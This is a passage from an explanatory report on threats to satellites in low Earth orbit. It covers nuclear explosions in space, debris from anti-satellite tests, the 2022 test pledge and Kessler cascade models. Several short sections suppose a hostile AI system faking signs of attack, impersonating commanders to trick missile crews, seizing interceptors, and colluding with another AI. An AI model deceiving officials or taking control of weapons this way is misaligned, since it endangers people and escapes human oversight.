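That is six months if k is 20 and about five weeks if k is 100. These values are only examples, but they show why satellites would fail over weeks and months, with the least protected failing first.

A nuclear explosion has disabled satellites on a large scale once. On 9 July 1962 the US exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 km above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. The electromagnetic pulse put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,450 km away. Electrons from the explosion later crippled about a third of the satellites then in low orbit, including Ariel 1, the first British satellite. Telstar 1, which relayed the first live transatlantic television pictures, went into orbit the day after the test and stopped responding that November. Soviet nuclear tests in space that autumn had added to the radiation.

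The electrons disappear when they scatter into the atmosphere, which happens quickly on low field lines and slowly on higher ones. A NASA model of the radiation belts in 1967, five years after Starfish Prime, still had to allow for electrons from the test. Most of the radiation had gone long before then, so low orbit did not stay unusable for five years.

In 2001 the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency estimated that one small nuclear weapon could disable every satellite in low orbit that lacked special protection against the radiation, within weeks to months. Estimates of how long the radiation would stay dangerous range from several months to about two years, depending on the explosion. Replacement satellites launched during that time would suffer the same damage.

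Far more satellites are at risk now than in 1962, when there were only a few dozen. According to *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (David, 2026), the DIA's 2026 report puts the possible losses in the thousands. The number that would fail is uncertain because companies rarely publish how much radiation their satellites can withstand. The explosion would create little debris, but it would leave thousands of dead satellites unable to avoid one another.

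### What officials confirmed about a Russian nuclear weapon

On 23 November 2026, the German broadcasters WDR and NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that Western intelligence services expected Russia to launch a nuclear-armed satellite before the end of the year. They said the satellite was called Sputnik-S and had been in the Moscow region for years.

Germany's Space Command and foreign intelligence service told Newsweek that they could neither confirm nor deny the story, according to Cook (2026), in *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*. MOZ's German-language article *Atomwaffe im All?* (2026) reported that a government spokesman said Berlin took the reports very seriously, and that the government warned against "excessive nervousness". A spokesman for the German armed forces would not discuss the story but said Russia was known to have the capability,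 according to News.at's *Russland bereitet womöglich Atomwaffe für den Weltraum vor* (2026).

Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov denied that Russia had any such plans and dismissed the reports as claims from anonymous sources, according to Jyllands-Posten's *Rusland afviser planer om atombevæbnet satellit i rummet* (2026).

The evidence that Russia is developing a nuclear weapon for use in orbit is much stronger than the evidence for a launch this year. American officials first accused Russia of developing one in 2024, and the DIA repeated the accusation in October. Western intelligence services also suspect that Cosmos-2553, a Russian satellite launched in February 2022, was meant to study the effects of radiation. Putting a nuclear weapon in orbit would break the Outer Space Treaty, to which Russia is a party, and a separate 1963 treaty bans nuclear explosions in space.

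Russia would have strong reasons not to use such a weapon. William Alberque, a former head of NATO's nuclear non-proliferation centre, told Cook that an explosion would probably destroy Russia's own satellites and those of its allies, including China. An AI system with no satellites to lose would still need a warhead, and governments guard those very closely. It might be more likely to trick a government into using one, for instance by faking signs of an attack, but there is no evidence that this would work.

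### How the methods compare

| Method | What it does to the satellite | Who is publicly known to have it | Is it reversible? | What it leaves in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-ascent missile | Breaks it apart | US, Russia, China, India | No | Fragments, some for decades |
| Co-orbital weapon | Moves, jams, damages or breaks it | China and Russia have tested relevant spacecraft; the US has not said what its orbital weapons do | Sometimes | Nothing after a gentle capture, many fragments after a fast collision |
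| Laser or microwaves | Blinds its camera or damages its electronics | China and Russia have lasers; the US tested one in 1997 | Dazzling is, burning is not | No fragments, but possibly a dead satellite |
| Jamming or spoofing | Nothing physical; it blocks or fakes signals | Many countries, including Russia and Iran | Yes, though errors can outlast the false signal | Nothing |
| Intrusion into control networks | Interrupts the service or takes over the satellite | Russia, according to the EU, UK and US; others probably | Usually, within days or weeks | Usually nothing, at worst a dead satellite |
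| Nuclear explosion | Ruins its electronics and solar cells | The US and the Soviet Union tested it; the DIA says Russia is developing an orbital weapon | No | Radiation for months or years, and many dead satellites |

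## What have destructive anti-satellite tests left in orbit?

No country has shot down another country's satellite, so the best evidence of what a missile attack leaves in orbit comes from tests. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) lists 6,904 catalogued fragments from weapon tests by the US, Russia, China and India, of which 2,773 were still in orbit. The foundation's *2025 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2025) gave 6,851 and 2,920, so trackers catalogued 53 more fragments between the two reports and about 200 came down.

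Tests have caused few of the break-ups in orbit but a large share of the debris. ESA lists 661 break-ups up to the end of 2025 and classes fewer than 9% of them as deliberate. Pardini and Anselmo (2023) calculated in *The short-term effects of the Cosmos 1408 fragmentation* that fragments from weapon tests made up a third of all catalogued break-up debris in June 2022.

### Five tests compared

Most figures in the table are from Pardini and Anselmo. The total for Cosmos 1408 is from Samson (2026), *Russian Direct Ascent Anti-satellite Testing Fact Sheet*. The number of Fengyun-1C fragments still in orbit is from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which used the US Space Force's public catalogue.

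| Target | Altitude | Mass | Catalogued fragments | Still in orbit | Recorded consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solwind P78-1 (US, 1985) | About 525 km | 850 kg | 285 | None since 2004 | Debris for 19 years |
| Fengyun-1C (China, 2007) | About 865 km | 750 to 958 kg | More than 3,500 | Nearly 2,500 in April 2025 | Almost 19% of all tracked debris in 2025 |
| USA-193 (US, 2008) | About 250 km | 2,400 kg | 175 | None since October 2009 | No lasting debris |
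| Microsat-R (India, 2019) | About 275 km | 740 kg | 130 | None since June 2022 | Debris for three years |
| Cosmos 1408 (Russia, 2021) | About 480 km | 1,750 to 2,180 kg | More than 1,800 | Some in June 2026 | Space station crew took shelter |

Sources disagree about two of the masses. ESA lists Cosmos 1408 at 2,180 kg, but most analysts use the manufacturer's figure of 1,750 kg.

A heavy target does not necessarily leave lasting debris. USA-193 weighed more than twice as much as Fengyun-1C, but none of its debris was left in orbit after 20 months. The US said it destroyed the satellite because a tank holding about 450 kg of toxic, frozen fuel might survive the fall to Earth. India built Microsat-R as a target and put it in a low orbit. China hit Fengyun-1C, an old weather satellite, at an altitude high enough for most of the fragments to outlast those from every other test in the table.

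Soviet tests between 1968 and 1982 also left long-lived debris. The Soviet Union repeatedly blew up spacecraft near target satellites to hit the targets with shrapnel. Pardini and Anselmo count 916 catalogued fragments from this programme, 409 of which were still in orbit in June 2022. These fragments and those from Fengyun-1C probably make up nearly all the test debris that remains.

### What the 2021 test did to nearby spacecraft

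On 15 November 2021, a Russian missile destroyed Cosmos 1408, a dead Soviet spy satellite, about 60 km above the International Space Station's orbit. According to Orbital Radar's *Kosmos 1408*, the seven people on the station, two of them Russian, sealed the hatches and waited in their docked capsules while the debris cloud passed close by. Russia's foreign ministry said the debris posed no threat.

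The danger continued after the crew returned to work. Pardini and Anselmo calculated the flux of catalogued objects, which is the number passing through a given area in a given time. Over the first six months, the fragments nearly doubled the average flux on the station and raised it by about three quarters on China's Tiangong station. They raised it by about 20% for Starlink satellites, which were 70 km above the break-up.

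Those figures leave out lethal debris that is too small to track, which includes most of the roughly 60,000 fragments larger than 1 cm that the break-up produced. McKnight and Shouppe (2021), in *Part III — Cosmos 1408 Breakup Observations One Month Later*, estimated that the test had probably doubled a satellite's chance of a mission-ending hit at any altitude between 300 and 800 km. They worked for LeoLabs, a company that sells collision warnings, but the results for the two stations make a doubling plausible.

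The fragments stayed in a fairly narrow band of orbits instead of spreading into a shell around the Earth, so satellites that passed through the band head-on were in more danger than others at the same height.

Early forecasts of how long the debris from Russia's 2021 test would last differed widely. On the day of the test, U.S. Space Command's *Russian Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Test Creates Significant, Long-Lasting Space Debris* (2021) warned that it would stay in orbit for years and perhaps decades. McKnight and Shouppe thought the fragments were fewer and heavier than usual, and so likely to last longer. Pardini and Anselmo reported a forecast that more than 95% of the catalogued pieces would be gone within two years and the rest within ten.

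The shorter forecast proved more accurate. More than half the catalogued pieces had come down within seven months, and CSET found that most of the cloud was gone by 2024. Rising solar activity probably sped this up.

NASA found that the Fengyun-1C test and an accidental collision between two satellites in 2009 together more than doubled the number of catalogued objects below 1,000 km.

### Why altitude decides how long fragments last

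Air drag brings fragments down, and the air gets much thinner with height. For a fragment in a circular orbit, the loss of height per second is

sinking rate = ρ × v × r × C × A/m

where r is the distance from the Earth's centre and, as before, ρ is air density, v speed, C the shape number (about 2.2) and A/m cross-section divided by mass. McKnight and Shouppe use 0.1 square metres per kilogram as a typical value of A/m for trackable fragments. With average solar activity, such a fragment at 500 km sinks at

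4.9 × 10⁻¹³ × 7,610 × 6.88 million × 2.2 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0056 metres per second

or about 490 metres a day. At 800 km, where the air is about 50 times thinner, it sinks by only 10 metres a day.

A fragment's lifetime is the sum of the time it spends at each height on the way down. The estimates below use standard air densities for average solar activity and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The right-hand column is for a heavy piece with a tenth of the area per unit of mass, such as a largely intact section of a satellite.

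| Starting altitude | Typical fragment (0.1 m²/kg) | Heavy piece (0.01 m²/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 km | 2 days | 3 weeks |
| 500 km | 4 months | 3 years |
| 800 km | 25 years | 250 years |
| 1,000 km | 140 years | 1,400 years |

CSET estimates that fragments in low orbit last more than 15 years on average, but the average is a poor guide to any one fragment because lifetimes range from days to centuries.

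Small fragments usually fall sooner than large ones of the same shape and material. A ball ten times wider has 100 times the cross-section but 1,000 times the mass, so drag slows it only a tenth as much. An aluminium ball 1 cm across would take about 45 years to come down from 800 km, and one 10 cm across would take about 450.

The Sun's activity rises and falls over about 11 years, and it most affects how long a fragment stays in orbit when that time is shorter than one cycle. At 500 km, the air can be 20 times denser at a strong solar maximum than at a minimum, so a typical fragment starting there would last about five weeks at the maximum and about 18 months at the minimum. A fragment at 1,000 km stays in orbit through many cycles, so it makes little difference when the break-up happens.

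Radar measurements that NASA reported in July 2026 fit this pattern. At altitudes of 700 to 750 km, the amount of debris from 6 mm to 1 cm across fell slightly from 2021 to 2025 as the Sun became more active. Some other regions of low orbit gained debris over the same years.

### Why low tests throw some fragments higher

A collision throws fragments in all directions. Those that gain speed along the satellite's path climb higher on the far side of the Earth, then return to the height of the break-up. After a break-up at 280 km, an extra 100 metres per second raises the high point of a fragment's orbit to about 640 km. Some catalogued pieces of Cosmos 1408 reached nearly 1,500 km, about 1,000 km above the collision. Climbing that far took an extra 260 metres per second.

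The low point of such an orbit stays near the height of the break-up. After a low test, the fragment therefore passes through relatively dense air on every orbit, which gradually lowers its high point. It stays in orbit longer than a fragment that remained low, but not nearly as long as one whose whole orbit is at 640 km.

Even a test as low as India's can endanger satellites well above it for a while. Most fragments that stayed near 280 km would have come down within days or weeks, but 31% of the catalogued pieces were still in orbit after six months, and the last fell after more than three years. Many of the shortest-lived fragments probably burned up before anyone could catalogue them, so the count of 130 may be too low.

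### Solwind and Fengyun-1C after 15 years

The American test of 1985 destroyed Solwind and the Chinese test of 2007 destroyed Fengyun-1C, satellites of similar mass at altitudes about 340 km apart. *Critical Number of Spacecraft in Low Earth Orbit*, by Lewis and Kessler, reports that all the catalogued Solwind fragments re-entered within about 15 years. Pardini and Anselmo date the last re-entry to 2004, 19 years after the test. Either way, few or none were left after 15 years, whereas 80% of the catalogued Fengyun-1C fragments were still in orbit 15 years after the Chinese test.

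The difference in height explains most of this. By the method used for the table, a fragment starting at 865 km lasts roughly 100 times as long as the same fragment starting at 525 km. Lewis and Kessler expect many of the Fengyun-1C fragments to stay up for decades or centuries. Over that time they could hit other objects and create more debris, depending on how crowded the orbit is.

### The pledge and the UN resolution of 2022

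Before 2022, countries had only general guidelines on deliberate break-ups. Under the guidance ESA describes, countries should avoid them or else carry them out low enough for the fragments to be short-lived. An international committee of space agencies published the first version of its debris guidelines in 2002, and the UN endorsed a similar set in December 2007. China's space agency belongs to the committee, but the guidelines were voluntary and did not prevent its January 2007 test. Russia conducted its test 14 years after the UN endorsement. Pardini and Anselmo found that 82% of all catalogued test debris dated from 2007 or later.

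The American pledge of 2022 is more specific, ruling out destructive tests of direct-ascent missiles at any altitude. According to Orbital Radar's *Anti-Satellite Weapons*, over 35 countries have now made the pledge, and Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Germany and the UK were among the first to follow the US. China and Russia have not made it. The 2022 UN resolution calls on countries to give up such tests but does not oblige them to. Nine countries voted against it and nine abstained.

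The American pledge appears to stand in 2026. FAS discussed it in August without mentioning a withdrawal, and the US has not carried out a destructive test since making it. But the pledge is a national policy, not a treaty, so a president could drop it. Meanwhile, The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that the Space Force was racing to deploy weapons to match those of China and Russia.

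The pledge also covers only missiles fired from the Earth, not weapons already in orbit. It would not cover China's test of October 2026, in which a satellite fired the projectile. FAS suggests extending the pledge to every test that creates debris, including tests of co-orbital weapons.

### Do the tests bring any military benefit?

FAS argues that countries could give up destructive tests without losing much militarily. Because a satellite follows a predictable path, a country can check most of what it needs to know by intercepting missiles or running simulations. Its rivals can already see its missile defences on parade or in use, so destroying a satellite tells them little new. Destroying one also endangers the tester's own satellites and those of its partners, and everyone knows who is to blame.

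This argument is strongest for a country like the US, which has decades of experience intercepting missiles. A country with less experience might learn a good deal from hitting a real satellite, and might want to prove to its own leaders and its rivals that the weapon works. But it could learn much of the same by hitting a missile that never enters orbit.

Russia has a broader reason to keep anti-satellite weapons. *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026), an analysis from the American think tank FPRI, traces Soviet anti-satellite programmes to a wish to offset American advantages and protect the Soviet nuclear deterrent. American forces rely heavily on satellites, so a weaker rival may see threatening those satellites as a way to reduce the American advantage. Owning the weapons for this purpose does not require a test that leaves debris.

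At UN talks in July 2026, some governments objected that a ban on tests would be too narrow, because it would leave countries free to develop, deploy and use anti-satellite weapons and would not cover weapons based in space. Others worry that limits on anti-satellite missiles would also restrict missile defence, because the two use largely the same technology. FAS adds that the US weakened its case in 2022 by citing Chinese and Russian tests but not its own or India's.

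These objections have some force. A test ban would not stop an arms race, and countries that already trust their weapons would give up the least. But it would still prevent another peacetime test like the one that destroyed Fengyun-1C.

### Would the pledges restrain an AI system?

A pledge between governments not to conduct destructive tests would probably do little to stop an AI system at war from destroying satellites. The missiles would still exist, and if FAS is right that they work without such tests, an AI system that gained control of missile-defence interceptors could use them without testing them first, so there might be no warning.

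The pledges might still influence the people who operate the missiles. In peacetime, officers in a country that has renounced such tests would have good reason to question an unexpected order to destroy a satellite, which could expose an AI system impersonating their commanders. During a war, the order would look more normal, and a pledge about tests would give the officers no grounds to refuse it.

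FAS expects the certainty of being identified to discourage governments. But an AI system that tricked a launch crew could leave the crew's government with the blame, because a launch reveals which country it came from but not who ordered it.

Two AI systems might agree between themselves to avoid creating debris if both wanted to use low orbit later. Radar would reveal a violation within hours, which makes such an agreement easier to check than one about hidden software. But by then the fragments would already be in orbit. The US and India limited the damage from their tests by choosing low targets, whereas an AI system at war would have to hit its rival's satellites at whatever altitude they orbited.

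## When does orbital debris start to grow on its own?

Orbital debris starts to grow on its own when collisions add fragments faster than air drag removes them. Each fragment then leads, on average, to more than one new fragment before it falls, so the number keeps rising even if nobody fires another missile. This growth is called a debris cascade or Kessler syndrome. Whether it happens at a given altitude depends mainly on how thick the air is, how many large objects are in orbit, and how many of them can steer out of the way.

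### The 1978 prediction

Kessler and Cour-Palais (1978), in *Collision frequency of artificial satellites*, predicted that as satellites became more numerous, some would collide. Each fragment from these collisions would make further collisions more likely, until a belt of debris surrounded the Earth. Some theories of how the asteroid belt grew describe a similar process.

They forecast that collisions would become an important source of debris around 2000. According to Kessler (2009), in *The Kessler Syndrome*, John Gabbard coined the name "Kessler syndrome". Gabbard worked for the North American air defence command and kept an unofficial record of satellite break-ups.

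Collisions eventually outpace other sources of debris because they increase with the square of the number of objects. Doubling the number of rocket stages in orbit doubles the number of explosions, but doubling the number of objects creates about four times as many pairs that could collide. Kessler and Cour-Palais had estimated one catastrophic collision about every 77 years for the 3,866 objects in the 1976 catalogue. By 2009 the catalogue held about 13,000 objects, and Kessler put the interval at eight years.

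*The Kessler Syndrome*, a 2010 conference paper by Kessler, Johnson and colleagues, lists four accidental collisions between catalogued objects. The collisions in 1991, 1996 and 2005 each left no more than four catalogued fragments. In 2009 a working American communications satellite, Iridium 33, hit a dead Russian one, Cosmos 2251, and the two broke into more than 2,300 catalogued pieces. The 1978 paper had predicted two collisions by 2009, both catastrophic, if debris grew roughly as much as it actually did. The forecast was close, though four collisions are too few to test it properly.

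The mass of a fragment decides whether its collision feeds a cascade. Tests suggest that a satellite breaks apart completely if it receives about 40 joules for every gram of its own mass. At 10 km/s, one gram of fragment carries

½ × 0.001 kg × (10,000 m/s)² = 50,000 joules

which is enough to break up 1,250 grams of satellite. A 0.68 kg fragment can therefore break up an 850 kg satellite. A 1 cm pellet can disable the same satellite, but that collision produces few fragments heavy enough to destroy another one, so it is the heavier pieces that determine whether debris keeps growing.

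### The balance between collisions and drag

Suppose that a shell of space at one altitude contains N intact objects, meaning whole satellites and rocket stages, whether or not they still work. Operators replace every one that a collision destroys, so N stays the same. The shell also contains F fragments heavy enough to break up an intact object. Five other quantities matter:

- V, the volume of the shell
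- k, the number of these damaging fragments that each break-up produces
- σ, the collision cross-section, which is the target area that an intact object presents to a fragment
- v, the average speed at which a fragment and an intact object meet
- τ, the average time before drag carries a fragment out of the shell

In one second, a fragment sweeps through a volume of σv. The shell has N/V intact objects per unit of volume, so the fragment hits σvN/V of them per second on average, which is a tiny number. All the fragments together cause F times as many collisions, and each collision adds k fragments. Meanwhile, drag removes F/τ fragments per second. Collisions between two intact objects add a further S fragments per second, however many fragments there are already. The number of fragments therefore changes at the rate

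dF/dt = S + (kσvN/V)F − F/τ

Fragments multiply without limit if they produce new fragments faster than drag removes them, which means that kσvN/V must be greater than 1/τ. Rearranging this gives

N > V / (kσvτ)

The right-hand side is the runaway threshold, the number of intact objects above which fragments increase without limit if that number is maintained.

F has dropped out of the formula, so the number of fragments already in orbit does not affect the threshold. Kessler and colleagues therefore argue that an anti-satellite test only speeds up growth that the intact objects would have caused anyway, and does not trigger instability.

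Take a shell 50 km thick at an altitude of 800 km, with k = 112, σ = 10 m², v = 10 km/s and τ = 100 years, or 3.16 × 10⁹ seconds. Its volume is about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ cubic metres, so the runaway threshold is

3.2 × 10¹⁹ / (112 × 10 × 10,000 × 3.16 × 10⁹) ≈ 900 intact objects

At 550 km, with τ = 5 years and the same k, σ and v, the threshold is about 17,000. The shell there is slightly smaller, so the difference comes entirely from drag.

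Both lifetimes are round numbers of about the right size. At the sinking rates given for the weapon tests, a heavy fragment takes roughly 140 years to sink 50 km from 800 km altitude, and about six years from 550 km. The two thresholds show the effect of altitude and are not forecasts. The calculation leaves out fragments that sink into the shell from above, differences in satellite size, and satellites that manoeuvre to avoid collisions.

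If N is below the runaway threshold, N_R, the fragments settle at a steady number:

F = Sτ / (1 − N/N_R)

When N is half the threshold, this is twice the number that collisions between intact objects alone would sustain. At 90% of the threshold it is ten times that number, and at 99% it is a hundred times.

If an orbit below the runaway threshold has fewer fragments today than this steady number, their number will still increase until it reaches that level. The unstable threshold is the number of intact objects above which this happens.

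### Fragment counts and the satellites of March 2025

In *Collisional Cascading*, Kessler (1991) examined the limits of population growth in low orbit. Kessler and Anz-Meador (2001) then defined the two thresholds in *Critical Number of Spacecraft in Low Earth Orbit*. They had good fragment data from only two satellites: Solwind, which the US destroyed in 1985, and Transit, a navigation satellite that researchers broke up in a laboratory. Lewis and Kessler repeated the work in 2025, under the same main title, with data from six satellites.

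Their formula is another form of the one above. The time a fragment spends in a shell is the shell's thickness divided by the fragment's sinking rate. The shell's volume is also proportional to its thickness, so the thickness cancels:

N_R = 4πr³ρuC / (kσv × m/A)

Here u is the orbital speed, and m/A is the fragment's mass divided by its cross-section. As before, r is the distance from the Earth's centre, ρ the air density and C the shape number. Lewis and Kessler also make a 10% correction for fragments on slightly elliptical orbits. For each altitude, they count the intact objects from there up to 1,020 km, because fragments from higher break-ups sink through the lower orbits.

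Their values for March 2025 include a cross-section of 18 m² and an average speed of 7.5 km/s. With the air density used earlier for 800 km, the formula gives a runaway threshold of about 450 objects between 800 and 1,020 km. This is half the threshold in the simple example, mostly because the satellites are larger targets.

The number of fragments per break-up, k, comes from two laboratory tests and three collisions in orbit, which destroyed four satellites. For one of the tests, researchers built DebriSat, a model of a modern satellite, to be destroyed.

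| Satellite | Mass | Fragment mass needed to break up a similar satellite | Fragments at least that heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solwind | 850 kg | 0.68 kg | 86 |
| Fengyun-1C | 750 kg | 0.60 kg | 142 |
| Iridium 33 | 700 kg | 0.56 kg | 25 |
| Cosmos 2251 | 900 kg | 0.72 kg | 112 |
| DebriSat (laboratory) | 56 kg | 0.045 kg | 145 |
| Transit (laboratory) | 35 kg | 0.028 kg | 95 |

Lewis and Kessler estimated each fragment's mass from its size and its cross-section per unit of mass. They got a rough size from the radar echo, and the cross-section per unit of mass from the time the fragment took to come down, or from its predicted lifetime if it was still in orbit. The results were not very accurate. The Solwind fragments added up to 1,169 kg, more than the whole satellite, and the Iridium 33 fragments to only 379 kg. Lewis and Kessler scaled each set to match the satellite's real mass.

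They report a median of 112 fragments, which is correct only if Iridium 33 is left out. They consider that satellite atypical, perhaps because part of it escaped the collision. The median of all six numbers is 103.5. Using 112 instead lowers the thresholds by about 8%, too little to change the overall result.

On 28 March 2025 there were more than 12,000 intact objects below 1,020 km. Lewis and Kessler found that this population exceeded the runaway threshold at nearly all altitudes from 520 to 1,000 km. It was at or above the threshold between 520 and 620 km, and well above it from 620 km upwards. With their values, the unstable threshold is about 13% of the runaway threshold, and the population exceeded it at every altitude from about 420 to 1,000 km.

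In 1999, just over 1,000 intact objects orbited below 1,020 km, and within that range only altitudes between about 800 and 1,000 km exceeded the runaway threshold. The new fragment data barely changed the thresholds, so nearly all of the change since then comes from the satellites.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that no fragment data are available from a high-speed collision with a rocket stage. This gap mattered a great deal in 2001, when Kessler and Anz-Meador found that no altitude below 1,020 km exceeded the runaway threshold if they left rocket stages out of their calculation. Leaving rocket stages out of the 2025 calculation makes almost no difference, because satellites now far outnumber them.

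### Satellites that can dodge

Both calculations treat every object as unable to avoid collisions, but many satellites can. Starlink satellites, which made up a large share of the March 2025 population, steer away from tracked objects automatically. Lewis and Kessler knew this but left it out because they thought the evidence on how well avoidance works was too uncertain. A year later, Lewis accepted that the omission had probably made their results too pessimistic.

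His 2026 model optimistically assumes that manoeuvres prevent 99% of collisions and that 99% of satellites leave orbit as planned after five years of service. It also places each constellation in an orbit with no older debris or other satellites. A constellation therefore fails this test only if break-ups among its own satellites would be enough to make the amount of debris grow.

Lewis applied the model to 16 constellations, some in orbit and others only planned. The number in brackets is how many satellites each full constellation has.

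| Result | Constellations |
|---|---|
| May exceed the runaway threshold | Starmind (1,000,000), E-Space (453,963), Starcloud (87,996), Project Sunrise (51,600), Stampede (20,000), Guowang (12,992) |
| Exceed only the unstable threshold | Starlink Generation 3 (100,000), OneWeb (637), Eutelsat Next (528) |
| Below both thresholds | Starlink's mobile phone service (15,000), Amazon Leo (7,774), TeraWave (5,280), Amazon Leo's phone service (5,105), Lynk (2,000), Telesat Lightspeed (300), AST SpaceMobile (243) |

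Only Starmind and the Chinese network Guowang exceed the runaway threshold under Lewis's initial assumptions. The other four cases depend on guesses about satellites whose designs the companies have not fully described. Starcloud crosses the threshold if its satellites have twice the mass and area of its 50 kg prototype. Stampede, a plan from Cowboy Space, could have about 40,000 satellites if they were the size of Amazon's, but only about 17,000 if they were the size of a recent Starlink. The threshold is less than one satellite at 1,800 km, where Project Sunrise's highest satellites would orbit.

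If E-Space's 10 kg satellites can manoeuvre to avoid collisions, the whole constellation of nearly 454,000 would stay below both thresholds. If they have no engines, the constellation would exceed the runaway threshold everywhere above 360 km, and the company could maintain fewer than 100 satellites at the highest altitude it has proposed.

Real thresholds may be lower than Lewis calculated. Older debris, other operators' satellites, explosions and abandoned rocket stages would all add collisions. Manoeuvres also work less well than he assumes, because trackers need time to catalogue new fragments and satellites that keep changing course are harder to predict.

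On the other hand, many of these constellations may never reach full size, and a runaway requires operators to keep replacing satellites for as long as the debris grows. Starmind's result may also need revising, because Lewis assessed the fleet that SpaceX applied for, and the licence granted in November 2026 excludes altitudes above 1,002 km, where fragments would last longest.

Dodging cannot prevent collisions between two dead objects. ESA calculates a risk index for each large object in low orbit by multiplying its chance of a catastrophic collision by the danger that the fragments would pose to working satellites. Objects that no longer work account for 96% of the total risk, and spent rocket stages alone for 65%. The risk is most concentrated at around 850 km. So even if Lewis is right that his earlier model with Kessler was too pessimistic about constellations, the older objects higher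 up remain a problem.

A further difficulty is that dodging may become less effective as debris increases. Gopalan and Honnappa (2026), in *Averting 'Gravity'*, model satellites that can process only so many collision warnings at once. If there are q fragments in a shell, the chance that a satellite fails to avoid a collision is

α = α₀ + (1 − α₀) × q / (q + Q)

where α₀ is the failure rate when there is hardly any debris, and Q measures the satellites' capacity to handle warnings. With α₀ at 5%, the failure rate climbs to 52.5% when q equals Q.

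In this model, the shell can have two stable states, one with little debris and one with a lot, and the number of fragments never becomes infinite. As the launch rate rises, debris stays low until the rate passes a tipping point, and then it jumps. In one worked example, operators would have to cut launches to 26% below the tipping point to return to the low-debris state. Fragment counts also give a late warning, because they stay low for a while after the launch rate passes the tipping point.

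The example uses round numbers that do not describe any real orbit. If a shell can have two stable states, as the model allows, a large enough cloud of fragments from a weapon could push it from one to the other with no change in launches. In the simple balance equation, by contrast, extra fragments leave the threshold unchanged. Gopalan and Honnappa study rising launch rates, not attacks, so this conclusion about weapons is an inference from their model.

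### How fast would debris grow?

An orbit does not become unusable as soon as it crosses a threshold. Kessler and Anz-Meador noted that some readers took an earlier version of the idea to mean that debris would immediately grow exponentially. In the Japanese animated series *Planetes*, a cascade produces billions of pieces in a very short time and cuts the Earth off from space. Kessler writes that he never meant the term "Kessler syndrome" to describe a cascade that happens within days or months.

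The balance equation shows why growth can be slow. If collisions between intact objects are ignored, the time fragments take to double in number is

doubling time = 0.69τ / (N/N_R − 1)

For the two example shells, this gives:

| | 800 km | 550 km |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment lifetime (τ) | 100 years | 5 years |
| Runaway threshold | About 900 objects | About 17,000 objects |
| Doubling time at 10% above the threshold | 690 years | 35 years |
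| Doubling time at twice the threshold | 69 years | 3.5 years |

A runaway at 550 km takes far more satellites to start than one at 800 km, but debris would then grow faster, because fragments have to multiply quickly to outnumber those removed by drag. Growth at 550 km would also be easier to stop. If operators stopped replacing lost satellites, N would fall below the threshold and most of the heavy fragments would sink out of the shell within several years. At 800 km, the same fragments would stay for a century or more.

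For the same reason, an infinite number of fragments is only a mathematical limit. Kessler and colleagues point out that reaching it would require replacing an infinite number of satellites. Long before then, operators would find the orbit too dangerous or expensive to use.

Fragments spread slowly between altitudes. Kessler and Anz-Meador estimated that most fragments heavy enough to break up a satellite would take a few hundred years to sink from around 970 km to around 800 km. Such fragments starting above 1,350 km would take about 8,000 years to reach orbits near 1,000 km.

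In more detailed computer models, a cascade would also normally take decades or centuries. These models follow individual objects and simulate random collisions over many runs. NASA used one called LEGEND to simulate 200 years with no launches after 2004, and the number of catalogued objects between 900 and 1,000 km rose throughout. Kessler and colleagues explain that this growth would eventually end because drag and collisions would slowly reduce the roughly 500 intact objects in that band to below its runaway threshold of about 400. In 2010 they expected that collisions would take decades to change the amount of small debris significantly, and that it would take much longer for debris to come close to cutting off access to space.

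ESA runs a similar simulation for all of low orbit, starting from the objects in orbit on 1 January 2025. It covers 200 years and repeats each scenario 100 times. In the scenario with no further launches, explosions caused by leftover fuel and batteries become less frequent and stop after 18 years. Debris still increases, because collisions among the objects already there add fragments faster than drag removes them. ESA describes this as the scientific consensus.

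In the other scenario, launches, explosions and the disposal of old satellites continue much as they do now, and operators complete and maintain the constellations they have announced. The collision rate then rises exponentially. After 200 years the total risk index is four times ESA's benchmark for a sustainable orbit. That benchmark is based on 2014 launch traffic and a 90% success rate in removing old satellites within 25 years. ESA says current trends could lead to a cascade "over the next centuries".

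ESA's study includes all the old rocket stages and dead satellites that Lewis leaves out, so it finds that debris grows even if nobody launches anything. But that growth takes centuries, which would leave time to respond. Neither study includes a war, and ESA's projection of slow growth assumes that working constellation satellites with engines keep avoiding collisions.

In 2009 Kessler warned that large constellations, giant structures such as solar power stations, or anti-satellite warfare could create conditions in which one satellite's failure led to many others in "a period of time much shorter than years". He gave no calculation for this, but it is consistent with the doubling times above, which become very short when the number of objects is many times the threshold.

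### Can chance start a cascade?

The balance equation describes averages, but collisions are rare and random. A decade may pass without one, and then a single collision can add hundreds of fragments. *Stochastic Dynamics of Low Earth Orbit Near Full Capacity* (Behera, Gopalan and Honnappa, 2026) therefore treats every launch, collision and re-entry as a random event, and finds that chance alone can start a cascade near the runaway threshold, even just below it.

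Random differences compound in this model rather than simply averaging out. If bad luck produces extra fragments, those fragments make later collisions more likely, and the next run of bad luck has a larger effect.

Just below the threshold, the fragments still disappear in the end, but they may first become many times more numerous. The closer the orbit is to the threshold, the larger this temporary growth can be. Exactly at the threshold, the chance that fragments will at some point reach ten times their starting number is one in ten, and for a hundred times it is one in a hundred. Above the threshold, a runaway is likely but not certain. Its probability is

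P = 1 − e^(−(R − 1)F)

where R is N/N_R and F is the starting number of fragments.

The formula also shows that chance matters only in a narrow range around the threshold. With 500,000 fragments, one of the cases Behera and colleagues plot, the probability of a runaway is 39% one millionth above the threshold and over 99% ten millionths above it. No one could measure an orbit's position relative to the threshold that precisely, and a single launch would change it by more.

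However, the model assumes that each break-up produces only one dangerous fragment. Real break-ups produce about a hundred at once, which makes luck more important. Extending the formula to k fragments per break-up means dividing the exponent by about (k + 1)/2. At 5% above the threshold, with k = 112 and 1,000 dangerous fragments in the shell, a runaway would have roughly a 60% chance of starting. This rough estimate suggests that the threshold is better treated as a range several per cent wide than as a sharp line.

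At 800 km, such swings would usually take centuries to develop, because collisions are rare even in an orbit near the threshold. Chance therefore makes the outcome harder to predict but does not make a slow cascade sudden.

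## What would a war do to low Earth orbit?

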